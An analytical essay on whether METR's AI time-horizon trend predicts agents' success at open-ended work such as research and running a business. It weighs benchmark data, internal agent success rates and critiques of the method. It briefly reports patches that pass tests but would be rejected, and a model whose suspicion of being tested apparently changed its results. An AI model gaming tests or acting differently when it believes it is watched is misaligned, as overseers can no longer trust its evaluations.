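This is the best evidence that the gap is a delay, but it is limited. The 30% figure dates from early 2025, and current models would surely do better. The comparison of slopes is less dated, but it covers few tasks and few models, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Kwa and colleagues say their checks don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. Every task in the messier half still had an automatic scorer and a stated goal. In the transcripts, agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information, and people running a new business face both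 problems every day.

A second check used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench figure may overstate the pace of progress on this more realistic work. Its human times are estimates for people who know the code well, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that these are too low for the easier tasks, which would make horizons seem to grow faster than they did. SWE-bench also counts a patch as a success when it passes the tests, but maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

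### Other kinds of work

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR later applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, covering models up to about mid-2025.

| Kind of work | Horizon | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
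| Tesla's self-driving | Measured by another method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | None, because longer videos were barely harder | Not measured |

Time horizons for computer use were short but grew at a normal rate. METR put computer use about two years behind software, which matches the formula above, since a 50-fold gap at one doubling every four months is a delay of 23 months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused some of the gap. "OSWorld", the paper that introduced the main benchmark for this work, traced 75% of the failures it examined to them. A gap with such a narrow cause can close quickly once developers fix the problem.

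METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differed. Self-driving's time horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold for a domain that doubles every four months, and would take more than five years to grow tenfold.

These nine benchmarks are a poor sample of human work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in them. Computer use was the only domain with short horizons, so the study couldn't show whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. METR also says it doesn't know the size of the gap between benchmarks and real tasks, or whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in rate. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for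 making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

### Progress where developers aim

Task horizons may be growing fast partly because AI companies train on the same kind of checkable task used to measure them. *How to game the METR plot* makes this objection, noting that METR measures a mix of tasks that developers are actively trying to improve on.

One comparison from Epoch AI fits this explanation. Epoch AI found the speed-up on its programming and mathematics measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. It suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setup. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

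Results on work that people judge suggest the opposite. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year, close to the pace at which task horizons grew. But the index uses freelance projects, which come with a brief. METR's November tasks that call for judgment are closer to open-ended research, and agents are still weak on them. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the CRUX trials, told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

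### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Some AI companies have begun to publish what they observe when their agents do real work. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern", which the company defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that between January and August researchers used agents more at every stage of research, but rarely for high-level planning. The researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves, so this doesn't show that the agents are bad at it.

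OpenAI published success rates in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. The rate depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail about 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. If those tasks were equally long and success fell with length as it does in METR's suite (a β of 0.6), the horizons for the two types of task would differ 16-fold within one company's research.

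*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue that the real gap is large and widening. It estimates each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, therefore about 12 minutes.

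The 133-fold figure exaggerates the gap because it compares a horizon at 50% success with one at 80%. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on their new tasks at 50% success. Assuming the usual curve relating success to task length, the models' 80% horizon would be about five and a half hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap is even smaller at 50% success, where a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of a little under two and a half hours, about one-eleventh of the 27 hours. These comparisons are rough because the numbers come from different months and models.

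Tasks that no agent could finish may explain why the gap is wider at 80%. Researchers sometimes delegate a task whose data don't exist, or change their minds halfway. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, whatever their length, and an agent has a 27-hour horizon on the rest. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones.

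| | No impossible tasks | 15% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 27 hours | 18 hours |
| 80% horizon | 5.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

The impossible tasks cut the 50% horizon by a third and the 80% horizon by four-fifths, even though the agent is the same. They wouldn't account for the whole gap that Naam found, but they make the 80% horizon a misleading measure of that gap.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. But four months is short, and researchers change what they delegate as agents improve. Suppose that in June they delegate only their easier two-hour tasks, and agents finish 60% of them. By October, agents finish 75% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate falls to 50% even though the agents have improved.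 Help Net Security's account suggests something like this happened, since researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks during the year while success rates generally rose within the difficulty categories. Naam may still be right that agents improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, but a fair test would have to give successive models the same tasks.

### One weak ability

Even if most abilities improve quickly, a project may depend on the slowest. Suppose a project needs five independent abilities, each of which is good enough with some probability. The project succeeds only if all five are:

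P = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

| Four strong abilities | The weak one | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.99 each | 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.9 each | 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.9 each | 0.8 | 52% |

Removing nine-tenths of the failures in all four strong abilities raises the project's chance of success by only 6 percentage points, while doubling the weak ability from 0.2 to 0.4 raises it by 13. If METR's horizon mainly measures the four strong abilities, it could grow for years while the project's chance of success stayed below 20%. METR's study of other domains similarly concludes that the timing of automating AI research or the economy will probably depend on the last skills that agents acquire.

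The abilities probably aren't independent, since a simple project may be easy in every respect and a confusing one hard in every respect. But if the weak ability is good enough for only 20% of projects, no more than 20% can succeed, so correlation can add at most 7 points to the 13% that assumes independence. Correlation can also lower the success rate, if the projects where the weak ability is good enough are the ones where another ability fails.

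The assumption that nothing can replace the weak ability is more doubtful. Suppose the agent finds a way around the weakness in half the cases where it would have caused failure. The project then succeeds 0.9⁴ × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) of the time, or 39%. Raising the four strong abilities to 0.99 increases this to 58%, a much larger gain in percentage points than without the workarounds. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem used a shared graph in place of memory and a proof checker in place of much of their judgment. In Project Vend, people compensated for the agent's weaknesses.

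Substitution is harder when the missing ability is judgment about what people want. An agent without a reputation can buy advertising, but it still has to choose a product that earns back the cost. It can solve this by hiring a person with good judgment, but then it is relying on that person's ability rather than its own.

The formula also treats each ability as either sufficient or not. This fits writing a proof better than running a shop, because a shop with mediocre stock earns less but doesn't fail outright. In projects like the shop, better pricing or faster programming brings some benefit even if the weak ability never improves.

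The weak ability may also improve quickly. If the odds that it is good enough doubled every six months, the probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 in two years. The project's chance of success would then rise from 13% to 52%, even if the other four abilities stayed the same. Someone who tracked only the software horizon would have no warning of this increase.

### Horizons and vending machine balances

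Vending-Bench 2 tests several abilities that METR's suite leaves out, but too few models have scores on both to calculate a useful correlation between a model's time horizon and how much money it has at the end of the simulated year. METR's older chart ended in May 2026, before most of the models on Andon Labs' leaderboard came out. Of the ten models whose balances appear in the earlier table, only Claude Opus 4.6 is on the chart. METR lists Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a horizon on that suite.

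A larger sample could easily mislead, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Any two tests will therefore correlate strongly across models from several years, even if skill at one contributes nothing to the other. A better comparison would use models released within a month or two of each other, or subtract each test's trend over time and check whether models that score above the trend on one test also do so on the other.

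The two trends can be compared, with some caution. The record balance roughly tripled in about a year, doubling every seven or eight months. At METR's latest pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. A doubled balance and a doubled horizon aren't equal amounts of progress, so these rates don't show that business skill improves at half the speed. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability, since none has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. The simulator's demand formula also limits what even a perfect player could earn.

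Progress among Anthropic's models looks less steady. Claude Opus 5 finished about level with Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 earned less than either, although the company's models kept improving at other work. Fable 5.2's suspicion that it was in a test may have lowered its balance. These results are weak evidence against a close link between general progress and success in the simulator. Every business that Fable 5.2 ran with real money lost money.

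### How firm the trend is

The argument that longer task horizons predict open-ended abilities also depends on the software trend being sound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times affect that trend. METR's analysis treats these times as exact, although some come from very few attempts and others are estimates. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, or less than two weeks for a doubling time of four months, so the estimated growth rate is much more reliable than the horizon lengths.

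Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would have misleadingly short times, and the doubling time could be wrong. In his note, Kwa mentions a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025.

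METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In an October 2026 study, Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, fitted to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs. A model whose horizon grew from 4 to 15 minutes had therefore improved only a little. His method also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

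The overall trend held after this correction. When Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the result looked almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. He doesn't dispute the exponential growth, but he warns that tasks longer than the current ones could bring another flat or steep stretch. Nobody knows whether going from a week to ten weeks will be as easy as the last tenfold increase.

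Forecasts of task horizons are less certain than the past trend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to METR's data, and they match the past equally well but predict very different futures. Kwa makes a similar point about a forecasting model that assumes each doubling of the task horizon takes less time than the last. Changing one poorly known setting that controls how quickly the doublings speed up moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

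It is also unclear why agents sometimes complete tasks far beyond their horizon. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of a task, an agent with a 4-hour horizon would complete a 32-hour task only 0.4% of the time (½ to the eighth power), but METR's curve gives about 14% for a typical slope. An agent may become less likely to fail once it gets through the first few hours, or some long tasks may happen to suit it. Fithian's data suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of one AI on one task all succeeded or all failed, while a model that treats runs as independent would predict about 60%.

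An agent that grew more reliable as it worked could be trusted further into a year-long project, but one that merely suits certain tasks might fail a new project however often the owner restarts it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses records of METR's repeated runs to estimate how the risk of failure changes during a task. This requires assuming that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. The paper also notes that it is still unclear whether tasks of different lengths begin in comparable ways.

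### Where the disagreement lies

METR claims less than many people who share its chart. In his January note, Kwa stood by the slope and by the forecast that the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in 2030. That date now looks late. If the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027, and even at the older seven-month pace it would get there by mid-2028. METR says explicitly that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every eight-hour job. But its study of other domains suggests that even where agents can replace people for only seconds or minutes, their horizons may grow to days or weeks within five years. The best objection to that projection is METR's own caveat that benchmarks are cheap to run, and so easy to train on, and that designers may pick domains that are about to see progress. A domain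 whose horizon stayed flat for two years while software horizons kept doubling would count against METR's expectation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects rapid progress, and her forecasts of the horizon proved too low within months. In November, after METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI speeds up AI research, developers may also fix weak abilities sooner, so every ability would improve faster. However, the public evidence relies heavily on an index of benchmarks, and Anthropic had other key findings redacted. Faster progress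 on benchmarks needn't mean faster progress in judgment. If research kept accelerating for another year and METR's staff still found no AI-designed evaluation useful, the argument that acceleration improves every ability would look much weaker.

Epoch AI's writers doubt that the speed-up extends that far beyond programming and mathematics. The best counterargument is that AI agents have also improved fast at work judged by people, such as the freelance projects. A speed-up on such work, measured over several years with the same human standard, would be the clearest evidence against their view.

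The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the vertical axis because the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. This objection is weak for METR's own suite, where human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates in the original study. Fithian also finds that human time predicts difficulty well there, apart from the flat stretch. The objection is stronger outside the suite. METR found almost no link between length and difficulty in video tasks, and Fithian cites the study by Mertens and colleagues as evidence that human time predicts AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Marcus's objection would be much weaker if human time predicted success in management or sales work as well as it does in software.

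Witkin's 2026 essay "Against the METR graph" criticises how METR measures horizons, including the small group of people who supplied the human times. ErnestScribbler's analysis defends the slope well, since it hardly depends on those times unless the errors grow with task length, but it defends any single horizon much less well. New timings by people chosen at random for each task could settle the dispute. If the doubling time stayed the same, Witkin's criticism would apply only to the level of the horizons, and if it lengthened considerably, METR's main result would be wrong.

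*How to game the METR plot* goes further and suggests that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. That seems mistaken, because METR's method doesn't use release dates when it estimates a model's horizon. As Fithian notes, the exponential growth therefore comes from the data. This error doesn't affect the essay's other point, that developers train for this kind of task.

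Repeated business trials could test the link between task horizons and open-ended work more directly than these arguments do. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 spent $156 for every sale and took in $63. Suppose Andon Labs repeated the trial each year under the same rules, with many more businesses per model. If the cost per sale fell below the revenue while horizons grew tenfold, the ability to run a business would appear to lag behind horizons but still improve with them. If the gap between cost and revenue barely narrowed after two tenfold increases, longer horizons would be a poor guide to whether an agent can run a business.
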